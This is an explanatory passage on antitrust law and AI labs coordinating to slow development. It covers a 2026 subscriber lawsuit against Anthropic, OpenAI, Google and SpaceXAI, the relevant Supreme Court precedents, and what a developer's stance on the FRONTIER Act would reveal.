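Developers that wanted relief from the race could in principle agree among themselves to slow down. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (which some reports now call SpaceXAI). According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow their progress, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers cite the public replies to Amodei's essay and the employees' open letter of July as evidence of coordination.

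The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. American law makes a similar distinction. Since a 1961 case brought by trucking companies against railways, the Supreme Court has generally allowed competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. It has been much stricter about private agreements. In 1978 it ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself could be too harmful to allow.

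The plaintiffs in the AI case still have to prove an agreement. Executives who say they share a rival's opinion haven't necessarily promised to do anything, and a promise to admit evaluators doesn't limit output. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News. The White House Accord doesn't clearly provide one, and Crowell & Moring warn that the accord's plan for regular meetings on standards may itself raise antitrust concerns.

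The legal risk is greatest for the agreements that would slow a race the most. Developers can probably share methods for testing a model, because a common test doesn't stop anyone from building a better product. An agreement to cap the computing power spent on capability research looks much more like a cartel that restricts output. So does a private agreement not to advertise extra safety tests, which leaders would need if they wanted to stop spending for show.

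These limits also affect how to read a developer's call for regulation. A developer that sincerely wanted relief from the race would have good reason to ask for a law rather than make the voluntary agreement some critics suggest, because a law can bind its rivals without exposing the developer to a lawsuit. Its support for a specific bill is a better test of sincerity. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which according to Crowell & Moring includes internal risk management and independent evaluation. The amendments each developer requests will show whether it wants those duties to be demanding, whether it wants them to apply to its closest rivals, and how much it would give up to have them replace state laws.
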